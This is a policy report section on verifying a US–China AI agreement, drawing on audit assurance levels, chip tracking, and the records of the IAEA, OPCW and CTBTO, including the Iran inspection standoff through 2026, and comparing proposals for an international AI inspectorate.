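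Brundage, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and colleagues grade audits of AI companies by four "AI Assurance Levels". Each level adds to the access auditors get at the level below.

| Level | What auditors can see | What could still escape them | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Answers from several versions of one model, and some internal documents, for a few weeks or months | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to bring out | Possible already |
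| 2, moderate | Part of the model's inner workings, records of computing use and staff in several departments, for months | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | All models in full, and any system or decision the auditors ask about, for years | Tampered monitoring equipment, or collusion among several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
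| 4, very high | All of this continuously, with surprise visits, several independent teams and chips taken apart to look for tampering | Methods of evasion that nobody designing the checks had thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels are for companies that agree to an audit, and the lower two depend on much trust. At Level 1, auditors largely take the company's word. At Level 2, they gather their own evidence but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A state relying on reports about its rival could not make that assumption. Brundage and colleagues think that a very sceptical party would not rely even on Level 3 when the stakes were very high. They suggest that checking cooperation between the United States and China might need Level 4, which they considered infeasible when they wrote.

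By rough estimates, a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and Levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Rivals would find the surprise visits and the access to weights harder to accept than the cost.

### A secret site

The access described so far doesn't help if the forbidden work is happening somewhere else. To rule that out, inspectors need information about the whole country, but they may not need to see any models.

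Satellites can spot the construction and power lines of a secret data centre, and analysts can look for unexplained demand on the electricity grid. But Scher and Thiergart note that there are tens of thousands of data centres, that only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips, and that these look much like the rest from above. They think searching might work for secret sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they prefer tracking the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory, then check samples of the chips until their owners destroy them. Inspectors could also keep track of the few hundred or few thousand experts who know how to build leading models or design chips, to see whether any have joined a covert project.

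These methods reveal more than the location of chips. A record of every chip sale exposes the makers' customers, and tracking experts means watching people who have done nothing wrong. A visit to an undeclared building may show inspectors a military programme that has nothing to do with AI, although *managed access* rules would let the host hide unrelated secrets.

The biggest gap is the existing stock of AI chips. Factories had made millions before anyone proposed tracking them, and a state could hide some before declaring the rest. It could also smuggle in chips or rent computing power in a country outside the agreement.

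### Seven inspections or three

If inspectors learn of a suspicious building, they need the right to visit it, usually through challenge inspections. Rival countries have to agree on how many of these to allow, and a dispute over that number once helped prevent a nuclear treaty.

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the difficulty, because a small explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. American studies also suggested that testing inside a huge cavity might muffle the signal a hundredfold. The Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of unexplained tremors.

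According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the American draft of 1961 provided for 12 to 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which offered three. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy accepting what he took to be an American offer of two to four. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted he had mentioned eight to ten, in informal conversations without an interpreter. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States lowered its request to seven in February 1963.

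The final positions were seven against three, although some accounts give the Soviet offer as two or three. Five was the obvious compromise, but apparently neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. Kennedy faced opposition from the military and Congress, and Khrushchev said that he had used up his credit with his colleagues by agreeing to three.

Besides the number of inspections, the two sides disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, who would be on the teams and which tremors would justify a visit, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The National Academies find it hard to judge whether a deal on the number would have led to agreement on the rest.

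In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections. He told the visiting negotiators that even one inspection would help Western spies, and he compared their assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). Ten days later the two sides agreed on a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water, all of which they could monitor from outside each other's territory. Underground testing continued for three more decades.

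The value of the four extra visits would have depended on how inspectors chose sites. If one of 50 sites is doing forbidden work, inspectors who visit seven different sites a year, chosen at random, have a 14% chance of visiting it within a year and a 53% chance within five years. With three visits a year, the chances are 6% and 27%. These are also the chances of finding the violation if inspectors always recognise one.

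In the simple cheating model described earlier, honesty is the better choice when the chance of detection is above 1 in 18, or 5.6%. If each round lasts a year, three random visits a year across the 50 sites are barely enough. If racing alone brings a decisive lead, the chance must be above 17 in 18, and inspectors would need to visit 48 of the 50 sites every year.

Real inspectors do better than random selection because evidence guides them, as the seismographs would have done in 1963. Suppose tips and satellite pictures narrow the search to ten sites, with an 80% chance that the illicit one is among them. Three visits to those sites in a year would have a 24% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 56% chance. Three well-chosen visits are therefore better than seven random ones, so a state bargaining over the quota should also care about the evidence it will have for choosing sites.

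Operators can stop a training run quickly and move its files elsewhere, so inspectors who give several days' notice may find the chips doing something permitted. The chips are harder to move, and records of their past work may still help inspectors after the run has stopped.

### Combining the evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the possible evidence into six "layers". A complete layer would cover all four questions an inspector has to settle, from whether the declarations are true to whether any chips are hidden.

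One layer is security features inside the AI chips, which would log and sign the chips' work and give inspectors the clearest view of it. But the inspectors would have to trust chips that one of the rivals may have designed or made, and the record of such features is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws in finished chips, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million AI chips at about $120 billion.

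Two more layers use separate devices, which both sides could examine and operators could add to chips they already own. One would record a sample of the data passing between chips, and the other would measure things like power use. The measuring devices are less precise, so a small forbidden job could go undetected within their margin of error. Either kind of device could contain a hidden tool for spying or sabotage.

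The remaining layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. They are the closest to being ready because none of them needs new technology. They work best against large projects, since a secret shared by a thousand engineers is more likely to leak than one shared by ten. Intelligence is a particular problem for a third-party inspector because it usually comes from one of the rivals and is hard for an outsider to check. If the inspector acted on every American tip, China would soon see it as an American agency.

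Combining layers reduces the chance that a violation will go undetected. If three layers each miss a certain violation half the time, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it one time in eight. If the failures are related, the chance is higher. For example, a state that controlled the factory making both the chips and the recording devices might be able to sabotage both at once. This is a good reason to combine evidence from machines with evidence from people, since an engineer could still report a violation that the sabotaged devices failed to record.

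Contradictions between layers can also reveal a problem. If the chips' logs show an idle weekend but the power meter shows a full load, inspectors know that something is wrong, even if they don't yet know what. Baker and colleagues recommend responding to ambiguous signs in steps, starting with a request for an explanation and moving on to closer inspection and temporary shutdowns.

The two technical overviews differ in emphasis on what could be done soon. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the layers based on chips and devices until research progresses substantially, which leaves the layers based on people. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, and that verification is probably feasible for many agreements even if governments need it very soon. States that wanted an agreement before the technology was ready would then have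 to accept more exposure than states that waited.

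## How existing international inspectorates work

Three international bodies already inspect states that have secrets to protect. The IAEA counts nuclear material, the OPCW visits chemical plants, and the CTBTO runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear explosions. All three have produced evidence that governments found awkward, but none can force a country to admit its inspectors.

### Keeping the books on nuclear material

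A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. *Safeguards* are the agency's checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The country declares all its nuclear material and describes the layout of every plant that handles it. A national office keeps accounts of the material and reports each change to the agency.

Inspectors treat a plant as one or more areas with measured entrances and exits. About once a year the operator takes stock, and the inspectors work out the *material unaccounted for*:

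material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant began the year with 500 kg of uranium, received 300 kg and shipped 250 kg, it should hold 550 kg. If the operator finds only 547 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The difference is almost never exactly zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether these causes could explain the gap.

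Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check a nuclear operator's figures by weighing randomly chosen containers and sending samples to the agency's laboratories. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent it. While the seals are intact and the recordings have no gaps, inspectors can assume that their earlier measurements still hold, which the agency calls *continuity of knowledge*. If they lose that continuity, they have to find the material and measure it again.

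### How much missing material matters

The IAEA judges a loss of nuclear material against a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for waste during manufacture.

Inspectors also have to detect a loss before the state could turn the material into a weapon. The agency usually aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month if the material is separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months if it is in spent reactor fuel, and a year if it is low-enriched or natural uranium, which would need much more processing. The agency uses the quantity and the time limit to decide how carefully to measure and how often to visit.

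This system works less well at large plants. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of the one at Rokkasho in Japan, and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors want false alarms in only 5% of years, they can raise an alarm only when the balance shows more than about 130 kg missing. They would then have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 260 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. With a monthly balance and the same 1% error, the 260 kg falls to about 22 kg, although a patient thief could take a little less each month. At plants like this the agency therefore also uses cameras, its own measuring equipment and inspectors who are on site whenever the plant runs.

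### What the accounts missed

Checking the nuclear material a country declares does not reveal material it keeps secret. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and until 1991 inspectors went regularly to its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to check reactor fuel. Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same centre, which the inspectors had no right to enter. After the Gulf War the UN Security Council required Iraq to accept much wider inspections, and within months inspectors found a large enrichment programme. Iraq later admitted that in August 1990 it had also begun a crash project to take highly enriched uranium out of the safeguarded fuel. It might have done this between inspections if the war had not stopped the project.

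The agency did better in North Korea. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples from the plant and its waste, and laboratories dated them. Separated plutonium contains plutonium-241, which decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the proportion of americium shows when the plutonium was last separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the waste did not match the declared plutonium.

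American satellite pictures then showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a *special inspection*, which its agreements allow when ordinary visits and information are not enough. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. In April the IAEA's Board, the group of governments that oversees the agency, reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. The inspectors had caught the false declaration within a year, but that did not get them into the two sites. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

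South Africa is the International Atomic Energy Agency's best example of checking a country that wants to be believed. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and in March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Inspectors had been working in the country for more than a year by then, but the disclosure came from him. The government then let them go anywhere and gave them years of operating records from its enrichment plant, which they used to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it had ever produced. Their first calculations did not quite balance, and they kept working until they had no sign that South Africa had held anything back.

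Outsiders also exposed several later cases. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. Libya gave up a secret programme in 2003 after American and British intelligence had followed its purchases. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at the site the next year. The agency's inspectors have been good at finding contradictions in a declaration but much worse at finding hidden sites first. This record leaves out states that chose not to cheat for fear of being caught, and any cheating that nobody has found.

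### The Additional Protocol and the yearly conclusion

The agency's members responded to Iraq and North Korea in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it also has to declare uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit these places, and any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths and have a laboratory look for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

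Each year the agency's staff draw a conclusion about every state with an agreement. For a state with only the basic agreement, they normally conclude that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. They conclude that *all* of a state's nuclear material did only if the state also has the protocol and they have studied the state in depth. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021 after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, according to the Associated Press (2025).

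These rules don't apply equally to every state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The agency has therefore never had to audit the full nuclear programme of the United States or China.

### Visiting chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires all 193 of its members, including the United States, Russia and China, to accept inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes in all.

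The OPCW also has to watch the ordinary chemical industry, because a plant that makes pesticides or ink may be able to make ingredients for weapons. The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, Schedule 2 covers ingredients with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts. Companies report what they produce to their governments, which pass declarations to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit a sample of plants. They give a Schedule 2 plant 48 hours' notice and may stay up to four days, while a Schedule 3 plant gets five days' notice and a one-day visit.

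Inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. If they take a sample, they can run their analyser in a "blinded" mode, in which the screen shows only matches with a list of relevant chemicals, so a company's unrelated recipes stay hidden.

Each year, a country can receive at most three inspections plus one for every 20 declared sites, up to a limit of 20, across its Schedule 3 plants and ordinary chemical plants combined. A country with 1,000 such sites would receive at most 20 visits. If it received all 20 every year and the OPCW chose sites entirely at random, a particular plant would have an 18% chance of a visit in ten years. Visits this rare can encourage honest record-keeping but would probably miss a single plant that was breaking the rules.

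### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

Any member of the Convention can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member governments, can block a request only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. Inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site while the two sides negotiate over access, but they may have to wait up to 108 hours after landing to enter the site.

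Once inside, inspectors work under *managed access*. The host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers, limit sample analysis to tests for banned chemicals, or let inspectors see only a few rooms, which they choose at random. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden part has no banned purpose.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. One reason is that an accuser may have to reveal its intelligence sources. It also risks retaliation, and the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can make it pay for a request the Council considers abusive. Members have also had gentler ways to raise a concern, such as private talks or asking the OPCW for clarification. Britain,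 for example, invited OPCW experts to confirm which nerve agent had poisoned people in Salisbury in 2018.

An inspection that finds nothing may also be worse for the accuser than no inspection. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a rival is hiding a weapons plant, and that inspectors would have a 60% chance of finding proof if the plant exists. Overall, they would find proof only 42% of the time. If they found none, the chance that the rival was guilty would still be 48%, but the rival would announce that inspectors had cleared it.

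Some governments have also limited their consent through domestic law. The 1998 US law implementing the Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. No president has had to use the power of refusal against a challenge inspection, but other members are unlikely to ignore it.

### Sensors in place of visitors

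The CTBTO can already do much of its work without visiting a suspect site. The nuclear test ban treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world, and about nine in ten are running. Seismic stations record ground tremors, hydrophones record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. The rest sample the air for radioactive particles, and some of these also check for radioactive gases.

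Seismic and radioactive gas monitoring support each other. An underground explosion pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of seismic waves. Seismic records alone cannot always distinguish a nuclear test from a large chemical explosion, but radioactive xenon seeping out through cracks can show that the explosion was nuclear. After North Korea's test in February 2013, a station in Japan detected the gas about 55 days later. The monitoring network recorded all six North Korean tests, including the first in 2006, when it was far from complete.

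The data go to Vienna, where analysts list and locate events. Every state that has signed the treaty can obtain both the lists and the raw recordings, so small states and superpowers see the same data and don't have to rely on each other's accounts of it. The analysts don't announce that a country has tested a bomb, because the treaty leaves that judgement to governments.

Open data don't guarantee agreement. In 2012 the Swedish scientist Lars-Erik De Geer argued from radioactive traces that North Korea had secretly carried out a very small nuclear test in May 2010. Other scientists looked for the tremor such a test should have caused, and later work attributed the best candidate to an earthquake. But people outside the organisation could check the claim, which they can't do when an inspector's evidence is secret.

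Host countries can accept this openness because the recordings reveal little about them apart from earthquakes and explosions. Records from an AI data centre could reveal far more. Hosts also keep physical control of the stations in their territory. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range in August 2019, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data for a time.

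If the treaty ever enters into force, members will also be able to request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. At least 30 of the 51 governments on its Executive Council would have to vote in favour. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, which makes it much harder for a suspected state's powerful allies to block one.

### Finding facts, declaring a violation and punishing it

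An inspector who finds something wrong usually has no power to do anything about it. Each body divides the work as follows.

| | Gathers the facts | Declares a violation | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors and analysts on its staff | The Board of Governors, made up of 35 states | The Board can withhold help and privileges, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions |
| OPCW | Inspectors on its staff | Member states, through the Executive Council and the yearly conference | Members can suspend a state's rights, recommend joint measures or take the case to the UN |
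| CTBTO | Sensors, and analysts who list events | Each government judges for itself | Once the treaty is in force, members can suspend rights, recommend joint measures or go to the UN |

Separating the job of gathering evidence from the job of judging it protects inspectors. A host country can more easily admit inspectors who only measure and report, and the inspectors don't have to weigh whether an accusation might start a war. The drawback is that governments with their own interests decide what the evidence means.

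The Syrian civil war showed how much can depend on which bodies have the power to investigate, name culprits and impose sanctions. From 2014 an OPCW team investigated reported gas attacks, but its mandate let it determine only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. A separate investigation by the UN and the OPCW named culprits, including the Syrian government, but ended after Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The next year OPCW members, none of whom had a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify attackers. In April 2020 the staff concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017, and a year later members suspended Syria's voting rights. The OPCW could now name culprits without the Security Council's approval, but the power to impose binding sanctions remained with the Council.

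### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Iran had not satisfactorily answered questions that inspectors had been asking for more than six years. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the questions concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Western officials suspect could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. Iran insists that its programme is peaceful.

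The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board postponed reporting Iran to give it time. On the day of the finding, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next morning. Israel began bombing Iran on the day of the planned visit, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and the United States joined the 12-day campaign.

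The agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, its most sensitive stock. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors have not been able to confirm where it is since the strikes. They normally aim to detect a loss of such material within one month, and by December 2026 almost 18 months had passed since the strikes.

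Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025 under a new law, citing safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Board that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites by November (IAEA, 2025). The two sides had also agreed on a process for returning to the bombed sites. When the Board passed a resolution asking Iran for full cooperation and information about its stock, Iran cancelled that agreement (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025).

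On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the war that followed damaged more nuclear sites. In June the United States and Iran signed a short accord meant to end the war. They promised to deal with Iran's enriched uranium through a mechanism they would agree on later. The minimum method would be "down-blending on site under the supervision of the IAEA", according to Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026). Down-blending means diluting the uranium until it is much less useful for a bomb.

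The parties soon disagreed about what this meant for inspectors. Grossi argued that the agency obviously could not supervise the work without inspecting, as quoted in The Hitavada's *Inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026). Tehran replied that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. The clause allowed both readings because it gave the IAEA a task without specifying how to carry it out. The accord collapsed before anyone could test it. Fighting resumed in July, and the 60 days set aside for a final agreement ran out on 17 August.

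In September the Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Western governments noted that inspectors had not entered any declared nuclear facility since June, and that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). In the following quarter inspectors entered only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). In November the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was.

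The standstill continued into December. On December 5, Iran's foreign minister said that talks with the United States were possible if Washington was serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The Strait of Hormuz was still closed and the American naval blockade was still in place. Iran's president had said in September that the country would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

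### Inspection that depends on consent

Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, defended Iran's refusal when the Board voted. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, argued that safe access to bombed sites was "materially impossible" under continuing attack, and that international law lets a state suspend a duty that events have made impossible to fulfill. He noted that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. He also argued that the Board had no violation to punish, because the agency had never reported the diversion of even one gram of nuclear material.

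The argument about danger has some merit, at least during bombing. The Western governments answer that the agency sees no technical or safety reason to stay away and is ready to return at short notice. Danger also doesn't explain why Iran hasn't reported its stock or the location of the Isfahan plant, which it could do without letting anyone in. Iran might fear that its enemies would use the information to choose targets, an extreme case of the trade-off between transparency and security.

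The objection about the missing gram is weaker. The standard safeguards agreement lets the Board report a state when the agency is *not able to verify* that no material has been diverted, so inspectors don't have to prove diversion. Without this rule, a state could avoid any finding by refusing inspectors access. But a finding under this rule would not show that Iran has diverted anything, and the IAEA has not claimed that it has.

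A state's refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating when honest states also have reasons to refuse. As an invented example, suppose other states think a state has a 20% chance of cheating, and that in peacetime 60% of cheats but only 5% of honest states would turn inspectors away. A refusal then raises the estimated chance of cheating to 75%. If the state is under attack, perhaps 90% of cheats and 50% of honest states would refuse, so a refusal raises the estimate only to 31%. The strikes made Iran's silence harder to interpret for the same reason. Attacking an inspected site can also destroy both equipment and evidence that inspectors spent years collecting.

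Iran also withdrew its consent in stages. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, removed some of the agency's cameras in 2022, and barred several experienced inspectors in 2023. Each step left the remaining inspections in place, so governments that objected had to consider whether a harsh response would end those too. The Board faced the same choice after June 2025 and delayed its report for 15 months. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the delay did not improve Iran's cooperation.

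The report to the Security Council did not bring the inspectors back either. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. In 2026, however, Russia and China, which can both veto the Council's decisions, had opposed the report, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged action unlikely. If the United States or China broke an AI agreement that relied on the Council, it could veto action against itself.

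## Proposals for an international AI inspectorate

An AI inspectorate for the United States and China would have to inspect the world's two most powerful states. Since 2023 several authors have proposed international bodies for AI, none of which has been created. The designs differ mainly in how much the two rivals would have to give up.

### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty meant to prevent *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Companies have already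 passed the upper limit, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and Scher and colleagues keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. A technical body under the council would coordinate the checks. Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would search for existing AI chips, and inspectors would have continuous physical access to the facilities that hold them. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members could also use challenge inspections. Because the agreement would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, inspectors would also interview researchers.

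The 16-chip limit works better for the upper threshold than for the lower one. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ but only about a week to reach 10²². Someone with a permitted cluster could therefore pass the lower threshold without approval, and inspectors might never know. A cheat could also secretly link 100 such clusters, which would reach the upper threshold in about a week if the slow connections between them caused no delay. In practice, the delay would be considerable.

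Scher and colleagues emphasize separate American and Chinese checks, so that neither government has to rely on the technical body's word. However, these checks would bring each rival's people close to the other's chips. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead among the draft's drawbacks, and they accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

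They also think that two countries are not enough. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, a third would catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore press other states to join, with sanctions if necessary, and would disrupt forbidden projects as a last resort. Most countries would be subject to inspection under a council on which they had no seat. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal in a similar way, but this draft would also require the two leading powers to open their own sites.

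### Inspecting the regulators

An international body could instead inspect governments and leave them to oversee their own companies. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states whose oversight of AI met international standards. Certified states could refuse to import goods made using AI in states that failed certification.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines a similar agency with controls on chips. Each government would require companies to notify it of their largest training runs, assess the risks, report how they use big data centres and eventually admit auditors. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. A state without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield expects the agency to grow in stages out of the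 existing network of government AI safety institutes, with trial inspections of data centres as the last stage.

Under both plans, a country's own regulator would do most of the close inspection, so foreign inspectors would rarely have access to model weights. Rival countries might gain little from this, because each would be relying on a regulator that answers to the government it distrusts. The chip penalty is also uneven, since it could put pressure on a country that buys its chips abroad but hardly any on the United States, whose companies design most of them.

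Events since 2024 have weakened the plan. The proposed agency would certify regulators, and the US now has little for it to certify. When Belfield wrote, a US executive order required companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

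### Sensors and automatic triggers

In the Uppsala data, inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties themselves. Leklem and Maheshwari therefore propose a new organisation that would rely more on sensors than on visits. It would deal with industry as the OPCW does and monitor remotely as the CTBTO does. Its Global AI Monitoring Network would collect power grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and readings that companies volunteered.

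Inspectors would make routine visits to the largest sites and additional visits when the network detected something unusual or a member state asked. An unusual reading could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically. Fear of retaliation has helped to keep governments from requesting challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and with an automatic trigger no government would have to accuse another.

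The difficulty is false alarms. If the network checked 1,000 data centres every week, it would take 52,000 readings a year. If 1% of the readings from innocent sites looked suspicious, inspectors would make about 520 needless visits a year. Cutting that to seven, the number the United States asked for in 1963, would require a false alarm rate of about one in 7,400 readings. Rivals who once argued about the number of inspections would probably argue about the sensitivity of the alarm, because it would determine how many inspections took place.

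Governments would also have to decide whether to publish the alarm's settings. Publishing them could help a cheating state stay just below the limit, but keeping them secret might lead an inspected state to suspect the organisation of singling it out. Much of the data would come from the inspected state's own grid and companies, which might falsify it, and the state could still refuse to admit inspectors after an alarm.

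### A joint secretariat for early warning

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a more modest bargain between the United States and China. Neither would have to stop anything, but each would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it through a shared body. National law would oblige AI companies, cloud providers and data-centre operators to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If the two did not match, the secretariat could request managed access. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

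Early warning is useful to both sides if neither expects a small lead to last, because each can then avoid an expensive emergency response to a surprise. A state that expected its lead to become permanent would lose by giving warning, and Daley accepts that such a state would have no reason to take part. The proposal depends on the two governments already wanting some restraint.

Daley's main worry is that solving one inspection problem can worsen another. Better AI tools for analysing the records would catch more violations, but they would also extract more unrelated information. A log that today shows only how busy the chips were might one day reveal how a company trains its models. If the governments cut back the records to prevent this, domestic opponents of the agreement could point to the remaining uncertainty and demand stricter checks.

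| Design | Who inspects | Whom | With what rights | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Chinese coalition (2025) | A technical body, plus the United States and China separately | All members | Continuous access to large groups of chips, challenge inspections, interviews | A council with two members at first |
| International AI Organization (2023) | The organisation's own assessors | National regulators | To judge a state's oversight against a standard | The organisation certifies, and members restrict trade |
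| International AI Agency (2024) | The agency's staff | National regulators, and later data centres | To monitor safeguards and carry out trial audits | The agency certifies, and chip exporters withhold chips |
| Sensor network (2026) | Remote monitoring, then visiting staff | Members of a multilateral treaty | To collect data and to visit after an alarm, on request or as routine | An alarm or a member state can start an inspection |
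| Joint secretariat (2026) | Staff under joint US–Chinese control | The United States and China | To receive chip records and request managed access | The two governments, under rules agreed beforehand |

### Which of the IAEA's tools carry over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) asks which working methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would be useful for governing AI, leaving aside whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". Krawec lists 24 tools that the agency uses to judge a country's nuclear programme. They fall into three streams of information: what the state reports, what the agency's inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news articles. For each tool, Krawec looks for an equivalent in AI model development and in the use of computing power, then considers how hard it would be to build, whether it would need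 several countries' cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start.

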